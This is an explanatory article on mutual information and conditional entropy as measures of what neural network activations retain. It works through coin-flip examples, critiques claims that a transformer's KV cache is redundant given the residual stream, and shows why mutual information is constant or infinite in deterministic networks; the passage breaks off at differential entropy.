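# Mutual information and conditional entropy as measures of what a neural network's activations retain about its inputs

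## Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Mutual information and conditional entropy come from information theory, the field that Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* founded in 1948. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains. Researchers apply both to a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, to argue that a layer keeps the whole input, has lost part of it, or duplicates what another layer holds.

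Such arguments need care because a network with fixed weights and no randomness is a function, and for a function several of these quantities follow from the definitions alone, whatever the network has learned. We can see when this happens from a few definitions, all of which can be worked through using an input of two coin flips.

### Entropy

Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem and treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. A measure of uncertainty about that selection, he proposed, should vary continuously with the probabilities and should grow with the number of options when all are equally likely. It should also stay consistent when someone splits one choice into two successive choices. Only one formula, up to the choice of unit, has all of these properties. For a discrete random variable X that takes the value x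 with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. For n possible values the maximum is log₂ n, which X reaches when all n are equally likely.

Entropy also has a practical reading as a length. Take four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Someone who asks yes-or-no questions, starting with the likeliest value, needs 1.75 questions on average, and the entropy is 1.75 bits. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, state the general result for binary codes that a receiver can decode as the digits arrive: the best such code has an average length of at least H(X) bits and at most one bit more. (They work in nats, the unit that natural logarithms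 give; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Now let the input be X = (B1, B2), two independent fair bits. Its four values 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/4, so H(X) = 2 bits. Four simple functions, standing in for networks, each turn this input into a representation Z. The first copies the pair, the second swaps it to (B2, B1), the third keeps only B1, and the fourth outputs B1 XOR B2, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. H(Z) is 2 bits for the copy and the swap. It is 1 bit for B1 and for the XOR, because each is 0 for two of the four inputs and 1 for the other two.

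### Conditional entropy and mutual information

Conditional entropy is the average number of bits still needed to specify X once Z is known:

H(X|Z) = Σ p(z) H(X|Z=z).

The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average entropy of X among the inputs compatible with each value z, weighted by how often z occurs. If B1 = 0, the input is 00 or 01 with equal probability, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. B1 = 1 also leaves 1 bit, so H(X|B1) = 1. If the XOR is 0, the input is 00 or 11, and again 1 bit remains. The copy and the swap determine the input exactly, so H(X|Z) = 0 for both.

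The averaging in conditional entropy matters because a single observation can increase uncertainty. The variable "B1 or B2 is 1" is true three times in four and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If B2 = 0, the variable equals B1, so its entropy rises to one bit. If B2 = 1, the variable must be true and no uncertainty remains. The conditional entropy is the average of these two cases, half a bit. Shannon proved that conditional entropy never exceeds the original entropy and equals it only when the two variables are independent.

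The chain rule links these quantities to the joint entropy H(X,Z), the entropy of the two variables taken as one:

H(X,Z) = H(Z) + H(X|Z) = H(X) + H(Z|X).

Specifying both variables costs as much as specifying one and then whatever the other still leaves open. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty,

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X),

and the chain rule makes the two forms equal. Mutual information is therefore symmetric. It is never negative, it is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and for discrete variables it cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies. For the four representations the values in bits are as follows.

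| Representation Z | Entropy of Z | Entropy of Z given X | Entropy of X given Z | Mutual information of X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (B1, B2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (B2, B1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 XOR B2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The column of zeros comes from the set-up. Each representation is a function of the input, so nothing about Z is left open once X is known, and I(X;Z) reduces to H(Z). A deterministic network with discrete activations has the same column of zeros before training and after it. (For real-valued variables the analogous quantity is differential entropy, which can be negative, and mutual information can be infinite.)

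Conditional mutual information measures what a second representation adds to a first:

I(X;Z2|Z1) = H(X|Z1) − H(X|Z1,Z2).

Mutual information also has a chain rule, I(X;Z1,Z2) = I(X;Z1) + I(X;Z2|Z1). If Z1 is the copy and Z2 is the swap, the second term is 0 bits, even though the swap alone has 2 bits of mutual information with the input. If Z1 is B1 and Z2 is the XOR, the second term is 1 bit, because B1 and the XOR together determine B2.

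The XOR also shows that a variable can provide more information about another when a third is known than it provides alone. Its mutual information with B2 is zero, because B2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value the XOR takes. Once B1 is known, the XOR determines B2, so I(B2; B1 XOR B2 | B1) = 1. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) uses the same triple as a standard case. Every pair of its variables is independent, and any two carry all the information in the system. A researcher who tests a network's units one at a time could therefore find no information about a property that two units jointly determine.

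### The data processing inequality

If someone computes Z2 from Z1 without looking at X again, then

I(X;Z2) ≤ I(X;Z1).

This is the data processing inequality, and it holds even if the computation adds noise, as long as the noise is independent of X. The proof expands the information in both variables in two orders:

I(X;Z1) + I(X;Z2|Z1) = I(X;Z2) + I(X;Z1|Z2).

The second term on the left is zero because Z2 depends on X only through Z1. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. If the computation is reversible, the inequality applies in both directions and the mutual information stays the same, which is why swapping the pair loses no information.

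Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, applied this to the layers of a feed-forward network, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before. Writing T1, T2 and so on for the layers, they obtained

H(X) ≥ I(X;T1) ≥ I(X;T2) ≥ …

so information about the input can only stay level or fall with depth. They also pointed out the price of the invariance. Any permutation of the input patterns leaves the mutual information where it was, so for a deterministic function the number is blind to how complicated the function is. A layer that scrambles its input beyond any practical decoding scores as high as one that copies it, a problem that motivates measures of usable information, which count only what a limited decoder can extract.

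### When one variable contains another

For discrete variables, "A contains all the information in B" means precisely that H(B|A) = 0. This holds if and only if B = f(A) with probability one for some function f.

H(B|A) is zero exactly when B is a function of A. It is an average, with positive weights, of the entropies H(B|A=a), none of which is negative, so it is zero only if every one of them is zero. That happens only if B has a single possible value f(a) for each a. Conversely, if B = f(A), then knowing A leaves no uncertainty about B, so every term is zero.

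If H(B|A) = 0, then B = f(A) for some function f, so anyone who has A can compute B and anything else computable from B. B also adds no information about any third variable X beyond what A provides, because I(X;B|A) cannot exceed H(B|A). The condition requires only that f exist, however hard it is to find or run.

Shannon returned to this relation five years after the founding paper, in *The lattice theory of information* (1953). He remarked that no single concept of information was likely to serve every application, and outlined another one. In this concept, the information in a variable is the variable itself, up to any reversible re-encoding, and one variable ranks above another when the second is a function of the first. The copy and the swap therefore count as the same information, and B1 ranks below both. *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction* (Delsol, Rioul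 and colleagues, 2023) supplies the proofs that Shannon's short note left out.

The relation is not symmetric. The pair determines B1, so H(B1|X) = 0, but B1 does not determine the pair, and H(X|B1) = 1. *A Group Theoretic Model for Information* (2007) describes the general rule that a deterministic coder's input is always "richer" than its output. For a neural network, this means that the input always determines the activations, so the only open question is whether the activations also determine the input.

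Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not by itself show which variable determines the other. Comparing it with each entropy does. Here I(X;B1) = 1 equals H(B1), so the pair X determines B1, but it is less than H(X), so B1 does not determine X. In a textbook treatment, Jeon and Van Roy write that if X fully determines Y, the mutual information equals both H(X) and H(Y), which is true only if Y also determines X.

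Some variables cannot be ranked against each other. B1 and B1 XOR B2 each carry 1 bit about the input and have identical rows in the table. Yet H(B1 | B1 XOR B2) = H(B1 XOR B2 | B1) = 1, so knowing either one leaves the other equally likely to be 0 or 1. A representation groups together the inputs it maps to the same value. B1 sorts them into {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and the XOR sorts them into {00, 11} and {01, 10}. The groups are the same size, so the two variables have the same entropy, but they separate different pairs of inputs.

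Two representations can carry equal amounts of information without being equivalent, and one can carry more than another without containing it. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) shows that A contains B exactly when the entropy of A is at least that of B under *every* distribution over the inputs. By this test, neither of the two one-bit representations, B1 and B1 XOR B2, contains the other. If B1 is always 0 and B2 is a fair bit, B1 has 0 bits of entropy and the XOR has 1. If B1 is a fair bit and B2 is a copy of it, B1 has 1 bit and the XOR has 0, because it is always 0.

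### The distribution over inputs

All of these numbers depend on p(x), the distribution of inputs, which the researcher chooses. The network's weights determine only which activation each input produces. Suppose B1 is 1 with probability 0.9 and B2 is still an independent fair bit. The input now has 1.47 bits of entropy. B1 carries 0.47 of them and the XOR still carries 1, so the two are no longer tied as they were in the table, even though neither function has changed.

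In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments, the input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary digits, so a layer that distinguished every pattern would have 12 bits of mutual information with the input. For text, there is no equally obvious choice of input distribution. A researcher might sample prompts from a large corpus or use a fixed list of test prompts. If the list has 1,024 equally likely entries, no activation can carry more than 10 bits about which prompt was used, however long the prompts are.

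Containment depends on the distribution only through which inputs can occur, not how often they occur. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) notes the usual convention of ignoring differences that have probability zero. If B2 always equals B1 in the chosen data, then B1 contains B2. If the two differ on one input in a thousand, B1 no longer contains B2, but H(B2|B1) rises only from 0 to about 0.011 bits. Delsol and colleagues regard this kind of sensitivity as perhaps the biggest flaw in Shannon's lattice, whose constructions depend only on whether probabilities are zero. They prove that entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information vary continuously. Conditional entropy is therefore worth reporting even when one variable does not contain the other.

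### Transformers

Much of the recent argument concerns transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, and the stream's value at one position and one layer is called the hidden state. Each layer typically has two parts. The first, attention, computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares each query with the keys at its own and earlier positions, then adds a mix of the values, weighted by those comparisons, to the stream. The second, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately and adds its result. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability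 for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

In the notation above, the prompt is a discrete variable X and a hidden state is a representation Z. Hidden states are normally deterministic for a given prompt and fixed weights, because any random sampling of the next token happens after they are computed. The data processing inequality holds from one whole layer to the next, but the vector at a single position can gain information about the prompt with depth. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position depends only on the last token and perhaps its position. Attention then adds information from earlier positions, so the mutual information between that vector and the prompt can rise.

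## Stating a claim that one representation contains another

The claim that the residual stream contains everything in the KV cache refers to two objects but doesn't specify enough to write down an entropy. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggests filling in the missing details by asking, "Mutual information of what, with what, given what?"

One of his examples is an image model that turns a text prompt and a batch of random numbers into a picture. Given the prompt and the weights, the picture is a function of the random numbers, so the mutual information between the picture and the random numbers equals the entropy of the picture. This equality holds whatever the model has learned. The mutual information between two patches of the picture, given the same prompt and weights, depends on what the model learned to draw, so it has to be measured.

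The claim that representation A contains representation B, H(B|A) = 0, is true by construction when the architecture computes B from A and nothing else that varies. It then holds for every setting of the weights. The claim is empirical when it holds for some weights or inputs and fails for others. Only an empirical claim is evidence about a particular trained model, because it could have turned out false.

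### The argument that the KV cache is redundant

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that a language model's KV cache is entirely redundant, because the model computes every key and value from the residual stream. Engineers usually treat the cache as state that a running model must preserve, and it takes up a lot of memory. Each token adds 136 KB on Gemma 3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model from Google.

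Let h(ℓ,p) be the hidden state that enters layer ℓ at position p, counting layers from 0. The layer turns this vector into a key and a value in three steps.

1. It divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant: n = γ ⊙ h / √(Σ hᵢ² / d), where d is the number of coordinates.
2. It multiplies n by two learned matrices. The product n·W_V is the value V(ℓ,p), and n·W_K is the key before the model adds information about position.
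3. It rotates successive pairs of the key's coordinates through angles proportional to p, a method called rotary position embedding. With R_p for this rotation, K(ℓ,p) = R_p(n·W_K). The value skips this step.

The weights do not change while the model runs, so at a known position the key and value are a function of h. Therefore

H(K,V|h) = 0,

and

I(K,V;h) = H(K,V) − H(K,V|h) = H(K,V).

Qasim and colleagues state both equations for every layer with full attention, where each position can attend to all earlier ones. The equations are correct, but they would hold even if W_K and W_V contained random numbers, since none of the three steps depends on training.

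The same paper also shows that, given the hidden states at all positions of any one layer ℓ, the cache has zero mutual information with the next token. Those hidden states determine the probabilities for the next token, because the remaining layers take no other input. This result too is true by construction, as long as "the next token" means the one that the model samples. If it means the next word of a text that a person wrote, the result can fail, because the keys and values of earlier layers might retain information that layer ℓ has lost, and the writer's choice of word might depend on it.

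### What the experiments could have shown

Qasim and colleagues tested six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, from four architecture families. They recorded the cached keys and values during a forward pass, recomputed them from the hidden state entering each layer, and compared the two element by element. The largest difference was exactly zero in every full-attention layer, at several numerical precisions. A non-zero difference would have meant that the recomputation code differed from the model's own code.

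They also generated 30 tokens from each model twice, always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding). One run used the cache. The other ran without a cache and fed the whole text through the network again at every step, which took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. For each of the six models, the two runs produced identical tokens. The run without a cache started from the text rather than from stored residual vectors, so the result supports the claim that the *tokens* determine everything in the cache.

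The third test was activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites a running model's activations with activations from another input. The donor prompt was a question about the capital of Australia, and the recipient prompt was a question about what language people speak in France. The experimenters replaced the recipient's residual stream with the donor's at one layer, let the model continue, and compared its output with the donor's original output. They measured the difference using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was zero at all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M and all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the patched SmolLM2 output "Canberra" no matter which layer they patched.

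No other outcome was possible if the code worked. After a complete replacement, the remaining layers apply the same weights to the donor's hidden states, so they must produce the donor's output. Qasim and colleagues give the same reason for the exact result. A network with random weights would also pass. The test can expose a bug, such as a position left unpatched, but it cannot distinguish between hypotheses about what the model has learned. Patching only part of the state, such as one position, can give different results in different models.

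### Other variables that determine the cache

H(K,V|h) = 0 means that the residual stream h determines the cached keys and values. Other variables could also determine them, so the equation does not imply the abstract's claim that the residual stream is the "sole information-carrying state".

The prompt also determines the cached keys and values. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, proves that the keys and values at a position are a deterministic function of the tokens up to that position, and concludes that the cache contains no information beyond the tokens. *Speculative KV coding*, a proposal for lossless cache compression, likewise starts from the observation that only one cache is possible for known weights and a known prompt, so its entropy is zero. If X is the prompt, then H(K,V|X) = 0, which has the same form and justification as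 the equation for the residual stream.

Some parts of the cache determine other parts. *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, Slim-Attention, that stores only keys and recovers the values by multiplying the keys by the inverse of the key matrix. The method requires that this inverse exist, in which case the values are a function of the keys and H(V|K) = 0.

The cache may even determine the residual stream. Magarshak argues that the first layer's keys identify the tokens. Different tokens have different embeddings, and a generic key matrix gives them different keys, because there are only finitely many pairs of tokens and a randomly chosen matrix has zero probability of mapping any given pair to the same key. The network can then compute every hidden state from the tokens. For such weights, the conditional entropy is zero in both directions, so the residual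 stream would also be redundant given the cache.

This reverse claim is not true by construction, because it fails for some weights. For example, a key matrix of zeros gives every token the same key. Architectures of this type also do not guarantee that a single layer's key and value determine the hidden state h they came from. Normalisation discards the length of h, so h and 2h produce the same key and value.

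### One layer or all, one position or all

The equation H(K,V|h) = 0 relates each layer's keys and values to the hidden state entering that same layer. Qasim and colleagues propose an inference scheme, KV-Direct, that drops older keys and values and recomputes them from stored residual vectors. They calculate the memory saving from a single vector per token, 5 KB on Gemma 3-4B, and write that it serves all layers, not just the one it enters. However, their pseudocode stores a residual inside the loop over layers, which would mean one vector per layer for each token.

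*AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, clarifies that KV-Direct stores a single checkpoint per token, at layer 0. Normalising and projecting this checkpoint gives only the keys and values of layer 0. For deeper layers, the software must run the network again from the bottom, through as many as L − 1 of its L layers. When Li and colleagues applied a stored vector directly to a deeper layer, the keys and values were wrong in all 34 tests where the comparison was possible.

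Position matters for the same reason. Because of attention, the key at position p one layer up depends on the layer-0 vectors at position p and every earlier position, so the replay must include them all. The table shows which containment claims follow from the architecture of a full-attention transformer.

| Contained variable | Given | True by construction? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and value at layer ℓ, position p | Hidden state entering layer ℓ at p, and p itself | Yes | Normalise, project, rotate |
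| Keys and values at layer ℓ, all positions | Hidden states entering layer 0, all positions | Yes | Run all layers before ℓ |
| Key and value at a layer above 0, position p > 1 | Hidden state entering layer 0 at p only | No | None in general |
| Keys and values at layers before ℓ | Hidden states entering layer ℓ, all positions | No, depends on the weights | Invert the earlier layers, if possible |
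| All keys and values | The prompt's tokens | Yes | Run the whole network |

The fourth row shows a limit to the result about the model's output. The hidden states entering layer 20 are enough to finish computing the next token. To compute the token after that, the model must process the new token from layer 0, attending to the keys and values of every earlier position in layers 0 to 19. The architecture provides no way to compute those keys and values from the states entering layer 20. A set of states can therefore be enough to compute one more token without being enough to continue a conversation.

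### Memory is a separate question

A cache can contain far less information than the number of bits used to store it. Magarshak bounds the entropy that each new position adds to the cache at no more than the model's average uncertainty about the next token, which is roughly 3.3 to 4.3 bits for fluent English. On Gemma 3-4B, the keys and values for each position occupy 136 KB, or about 1.1 million bits. So even when I(K,V;h) equals the full entropy H(K,V), that entropy may be only a few bits per token, and the equation can't be used to predict how much memory a scheme will save.

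The memory saved depends on which vectors the software stores. With one vector per layer, Gemma 3-4B needs 34 × 5 KB = 170 KB per token, more than the 136 KB of the cache. Li and colleagues attribute this to grouped-query attention, a common design in which several query heads share one key and one value, so a layer's key and value together can be shorter than its hidden state. Storing only the vector that enters layer 0 takes 5 KB per token, but it saves almost no work compared with starting again from the text. That vector is just the token's entry in the embedding table, which the model can look up from the token's number, and the number takes only a few bytes to store.

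The figure of 136 KB applies only to recent tokens, because most of Gemma's layers attend to a limited window and discard older keys and values. Li and colleagues count only the five layers that keep the full history, which store 20 KB per token. For tokens that have left the window, the saving is fourfold (5 KB against 20 KB) rather than 27-fold.

Replaying the computation from a layer-0 checkpoint takes time. Qasim and colleagues report that recomputing keys and values for 500 tokens took 0.2 to 0.3 times as long as reading them from memory, but they timed the projection from residual vectors that were already available, not the replay. Li and colleagues measured the whole process on Llama-3.1-8B with contexts of about 32,000 tokens. A 32 GB device could hold 13 inactive sessions when it kept only layer-0 checkpoints, compared with one when it kept full caches. A woken session took 6.3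 seconds to produce its first new token, compared with 0.13 seconds when the cache was in place.

That may be a good tradeoff for a server with many idle conversations, and engineers had made similar tradeoffs before anyone described them as a result about information. Tomar and colleagues stored each layer's normalised input in low precision and recomputed keys and values as needed. In models without grouped-query attention, this replaces two tensors with one of the same size, which halves the memory even before the savings from lower precision. For models with grouped-query attention, they had to add a compression step.

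### Position and rounding as omitted conditions

A containment claim can fail because its conditioning set leaves out one small variable, such as the offset of a sliding window. Gemma 3-4B uses sliding-window attention in 29 of its 34 layers. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed the cache of these layers from hidden states, the values matched exactly but the keys did not. They attribute the error to how the keys are rotated. If a window starts at offset w, the model rotates the key at position j by R_{j−w}, but the recomputation used R_j, which is the same only when w is 0.

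Li and colleagues identify two faults. The sliding-window layers set their rotation angles using a constant of 10,000, while the other layers use 1 million. This constant is the same for every token, so using the wrong one is an error in the function that computes the keys and values. The position index p differs from token to token, and the software cannot recover it from the hidden state h once the window has moved on. The index therefore belongs in the conditioning set, and the correct claim is H(K,V|h,p) = 0. Storing the index takes four bytes per token. With the index and the right constant, Li and colleagues reproduced every key and value exactly in Gemma 3-1B and 4B, on sequences longer than the window.

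Knowing the position was also an unstated condition in the full-attention case. Suppose the same word occurs at positions 3 and 7. Both occurrences enter layer 0 with the same embedding and receive the same value vector, but the model rotates their keys by different angles. If the two positions are equally likely, the hidden state alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the key. This condition is easy to overlook because an ordinary cache stores its entries in order, which supplies the position.

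Recomputing Gemma's states without the model's window and position rules cut its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance level. The model had reproduced its 30 tokens exactly when the experimenters reran it from the text, so the drop reflects a faulty reconstruction, not a loss of information in the network.

Rounding adds another condition, because computers add floating-point numbers with a small error that depends on the order of the additions. Two programs that compute the same formula can therefore give different results. Qasim and colleagues' proof covers only arithmetic that keeps the order of operations. Li and colleagues found that splitting one computation into different chunks shifted the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, by up to 1.25. When they replayed the computation with the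 original chunks and software, the difference was zero.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation with and without a cache in three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a controlled comparison, about 1% of token choices differed in 16-bit arithmetic and none in 32-bit arithmetic. They also report that all 31,500 of their main pairs of 16-bit runs diverged, with an average divergence roughly a hundred times that of the controlled 16-bit run. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the controlled comparison is safer to rely on. H(K,V|h,p) is still zero for a fixed program, because each program computes K and V as a function of h and p. But whether results with and without a cache are bit-identical depends on the software as well as the architecture.

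Chodavarapu and Xu then patched hidden states from the cached run into the uncached run, but this did not make the two outputs converge, even when they patched every layer. They infer that the difference is in the cache, not the residual stream. This seems to contradict the perfect patching result on SmolLM2, but the two experiments have different conditioning sets. Qasim and colleagues replaced the complete stream and measured the output immediately afterward. Chodavarapu and Xu patched a single decoding step and measured outputs over up to 32 steps, with every later step computing its own hidden states as before.

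### Questions to answer before measuring

Suppose someone claims that, in a full-attention language model, the hidden state at layer 20 contains everything in the hidden state at layer 10. Whether this claim describes anything measurable depends on the answers to five questions.

- *Which variables?* "The hidden state" may mean one vector at the last position or the vectors at all positions. Layer 20's last vector might retain everything in layer 10's last vector and still not determine layer 10's vectors elsewhere.
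- *Which inputs?* On a list of 1,024 test prompts, the claim holds as soon as no two prompts share a hidden state at layer 20, because layer 20 then identifies the prompt and the prompt determines layer 10. The same claim about all possible prompts is much stronger.
- *Given what?* The weights, the positions and the numerical precision normally belong in the conditioning set. The prompt does not. Once the prompt is given, every activation in the network has zero entropy and any containment claim comes out true.
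- *In which direction?* Layer 10 at all positions determines layer 20 at all positions, because the model computes one from the other. The claim as worded runs the opposite way, and the architecture does not guarantee it.
- *Would a random network pass?* If it would, the result is no evidence of anything the model learned, even when the claim is not true by construction. Magarshak's argument about first-layer keys is an example: it fails for a matrix of zeros but holds for almost every random matrix, so finding that a trained model satisfies it reveals nothing about the training.

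## Why mutual information breaks down in deterministic networks

The mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers is usually the same for a trained network as for one with random weights. If a layer maps different inputs to different activations, the mutual information depends only on how the researcher models the inputs. It is constant for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones.

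Suppose a single neuron computes T = tanh(wX), where w is its weight and tanh is an S-shaped function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Let X take the eight values −7/8, −5/8, and so on up to 7/8 with equal probability, so that H(X) = 3 bits. Because tanh is strictly increasing, any nonzero w gives eight different outputs, and I(X;T) = 3 bits. If w = 0, every output is 0 and I(X;T) = 0 bits. With w = 0.1, all eight outputs lie between −0.09 and 0.09. With w = 10, the two largest inputs give about 0.9999925 and 0.99999995. The mutual information is 3 bits in both cases because it depends on which outputs differ, not on how far apart they are. An estimate that sorts the outputs into bins of fixed width does change with w.

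### Discrete inputs

For any deterministic layer T with discrete inputs, I(X;T) = H(T), as with the functions of two coin flips. H(T) is at most H(X), and equals it exactly when the layer is injective on the inputs that occur, meaning that no two of them give the same activation. For a dataset of n distinct, equally weighted examples, an injective layer therefore has log₂ n bits of mutual information with the input.

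Layers are normally injective, for the reason Magarshak gave for first-layer keys. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a random weight matrix W, adds biases and applies a strictly increasing activation function. Two different inputs x and x′ give the same output only if W(x − x′) = 0, which has probability zero for each of the finitely many pairs. The next layer then receives n distinct vectors, and the same argument applies to it.

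Trained weights are not random draws, so this argument does not strictly rule out collisions after training, but a collision would require training to produce one of the exceptional matrices exactly. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, cite an experiment in which the mutual information stayed at log n throughout training.

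The argument needs only one row of W, so it applies even to a layer with a single neuron. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that a real-valued layer can encode the data in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, even if it has fewer neurons than the layer before. The hidden layers of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh network narrow from 10 units to 3, but for almost all weights, each layer still has the full 12 bits of information about the input.

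### Layers that merge inputs

Some activation functions do merge inputs. ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it sends all negative inputs to the same value. Take a neuron T = ReLU(X + b) with the same eight inputs. If k of them give an output of zero (with k at least 1), then

I(X;T) = 3 − (k/8) log₂ k bits.

For any b between −1/8 and 1/8, four inputs produce an output of zero and the mutual information is 2 bits. When b rises just above 1/8, one of those four inputs produces a unique nonzero output and the mutual information jumps to 2.41 bits. It stays constant between such jumps. Amjad and Geiger point out that its gradient with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it as a training objective.

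A whole layer merges two inputs only if every unit gives them the same output. Adding a second unit, ReLU(−X), alongside the neuron with b = 0 restores the mutual information to 3 bits.

A layer of k units with step activations, which output only 0 or 1, has at most 2ᵏ possible activations and so carries at most k bits of information about anything. Ten such units must therefore give the same activation to many images from a dataset of 60,000 distinct ones, which has 15.9 bits of entropy. Narrowness forces this merging on a finite dataset only when each unit has few possible values. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) lists binary and ternary networks, along with a classifier's final choice of class, among the cases where the mutual information with the input is finite and worth estimating.

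### Continuous inputs

The formula H(X) − H(X|T) no longer works when X is continuous, because H(X) is infinite. The general definition instead divides the values of each variable into finitely many cells. For a partition P of the inputs and a partition Q of the activations, let [X]_P and [T]_Q be the labels of the cells that X and T fall into. These labels are discrete, so their mutual information is finite, and

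I(X;T) = sup I([X]_P ; [T]_Q),

where the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all finite partitions P and Q.

If T = f(X) has a continuous part, meaning that with some probability p > 0 it falls among values that each have probability zero, then I(X;T) is infinite.

1. Choose a whole number m. Put every value of T that has positive probability into one cell, and cut the remaining values into m cells with probability p/m each.
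2. Partition the inputs to match, so that two inputs share a cell exactly when f sends them to the same cell of T.
3. The cell of X now determines the cell of T, so the mutual information between the two labels equals the entropy of T's label.
4. The m equal cells contribute m × (p/m) × log₂(m/p) = p log₂(m/p) bits to that entropy.

This contribution grows without limit as m increases, so the supremum, and therefore the mutual information, is infinite. For the tanh neuron with X uniform between −1 and 1 and any nonzero w, p is 1, so a partition into 1,024 cells gives 10 bits and one into about a million cells gives 20.

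A layer can have infinite mutual information with its input and still discard part of it. Let the input X = (X1, X2) be uniform on a square. A layer that outputs only X1 has infinite mutual information with X, and so does a layer that outputs both coordinates.

### Which networks have infinite mutual information

Amjad and Geiger proved that the mutual information between the input and each layer's activations is infinite for almost every choice of weight matrices if two conditions hold. First, the input distribution must have a component with a probability density that is continuous on a closed and bounded set. Second, the activation function must either have a continuous, strictly positive derivative, as tanh and the sigmoid do, or be bi-Lipschitz. A function is bi-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs always lies between two fixed positive multiples of the distance between the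 inputs. Leaky ReLU meets this condition, since it has a small positive slope for negative inputs, where ReLU is flat.

The proof divides a layer's activation space into cubes of side 1/m and tracks how a lower bound on the entropy of the cube label grows with m. For an input with a density in N dimensions, the bound grows like N log m. Almost every weight matrix preserves this growth rate up to the width of the next layer, and the permitted activation functions preserve it too. The bound at any layer therefore grows like log m times the width of the narrowest layer so far, counting the input. That width is at least 1, so the entropy has no upper limit as m increases. The proof also covers layers wider than the input, whose activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface and so have no density.

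GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, meets neither condition because it dips slightly before it rises, but the partition argument still covers it. A network of linear layers and GELUs is an analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) note in a related proof in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* that the zeros of a nonzero analytic function have measure zero. So if X has a density and the layer is not constant, the layer takes each single value with probability zero, and its mutual information with X is infinite.

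ReLU networks can be exceptions. Let X be uniform on two separate intervals, 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, and let

f(x) = ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − 1/2).

This function is 0 up to a, rises to 1/2 over the next half unit and then stays there. If a is between 1 and 1.5, the whole rise falls in the gap between the intervals. The output then has two equally likely values, so I(X;f(X)) is 1 bit. If a is 0.99, a small fraction of the inputs fall on the slope, so the output has a small continuous part and the mutual information is infinite.

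This example, adapted from one by Amjad and Geiger, contradicts a common simplification. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, write that I(X;f(X)) is infinite for a continuous X and any continuous, non-constant f. In the example, f is continuous and non-constant, but I(X;f(X)) can be 1 bit. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) states more cautiously that the value can be infinite "under common conditions".

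*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) uses the same kind of exception to construct ReLU networks whose activations have finite mutual information with a clustered input, given the class label. It adds that trained networks behave this way in practice, citing neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to draw all activations of one class towards a single point. This is weak support, because the mutual information is finite only if the activations take a discrete set of values. It remains infinite if they vary continuously, even if they are very close together.

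Researchers often choose whether to treat the inputs as continuous. Geiger notes that they model pixel values as continuous although an image file stores them as whole numbers. This choice changes the mutual information between the input and the output of an injective tanh layer. For a dataset of 60,000 distinct greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, the mutual information is 15.9 bits if the input is a random draw from the dataset. If the input follows a distribution over all possible images of this format, the mutual information is that distribution's entropy, which is at most 6,272 bits. If brightness is modelled as continuous, the mutual information is infinite. The layer's weights do not affect any of these values.

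Amjad and Geiger conclude that, in the continuous case, a finite estimate from samples depends more on the estimator and the dataset than on the true mutual information. The true value stays infinite throughout training, so any rise or fall in the estimates cannot reflect a change in it.

### Why differential entropy does not help

Differential entropy extends the entropy formula to a variable with a density p by replacing the sum with an integral:

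h(T) = −∫ p(t) log₂ p(t) dt.

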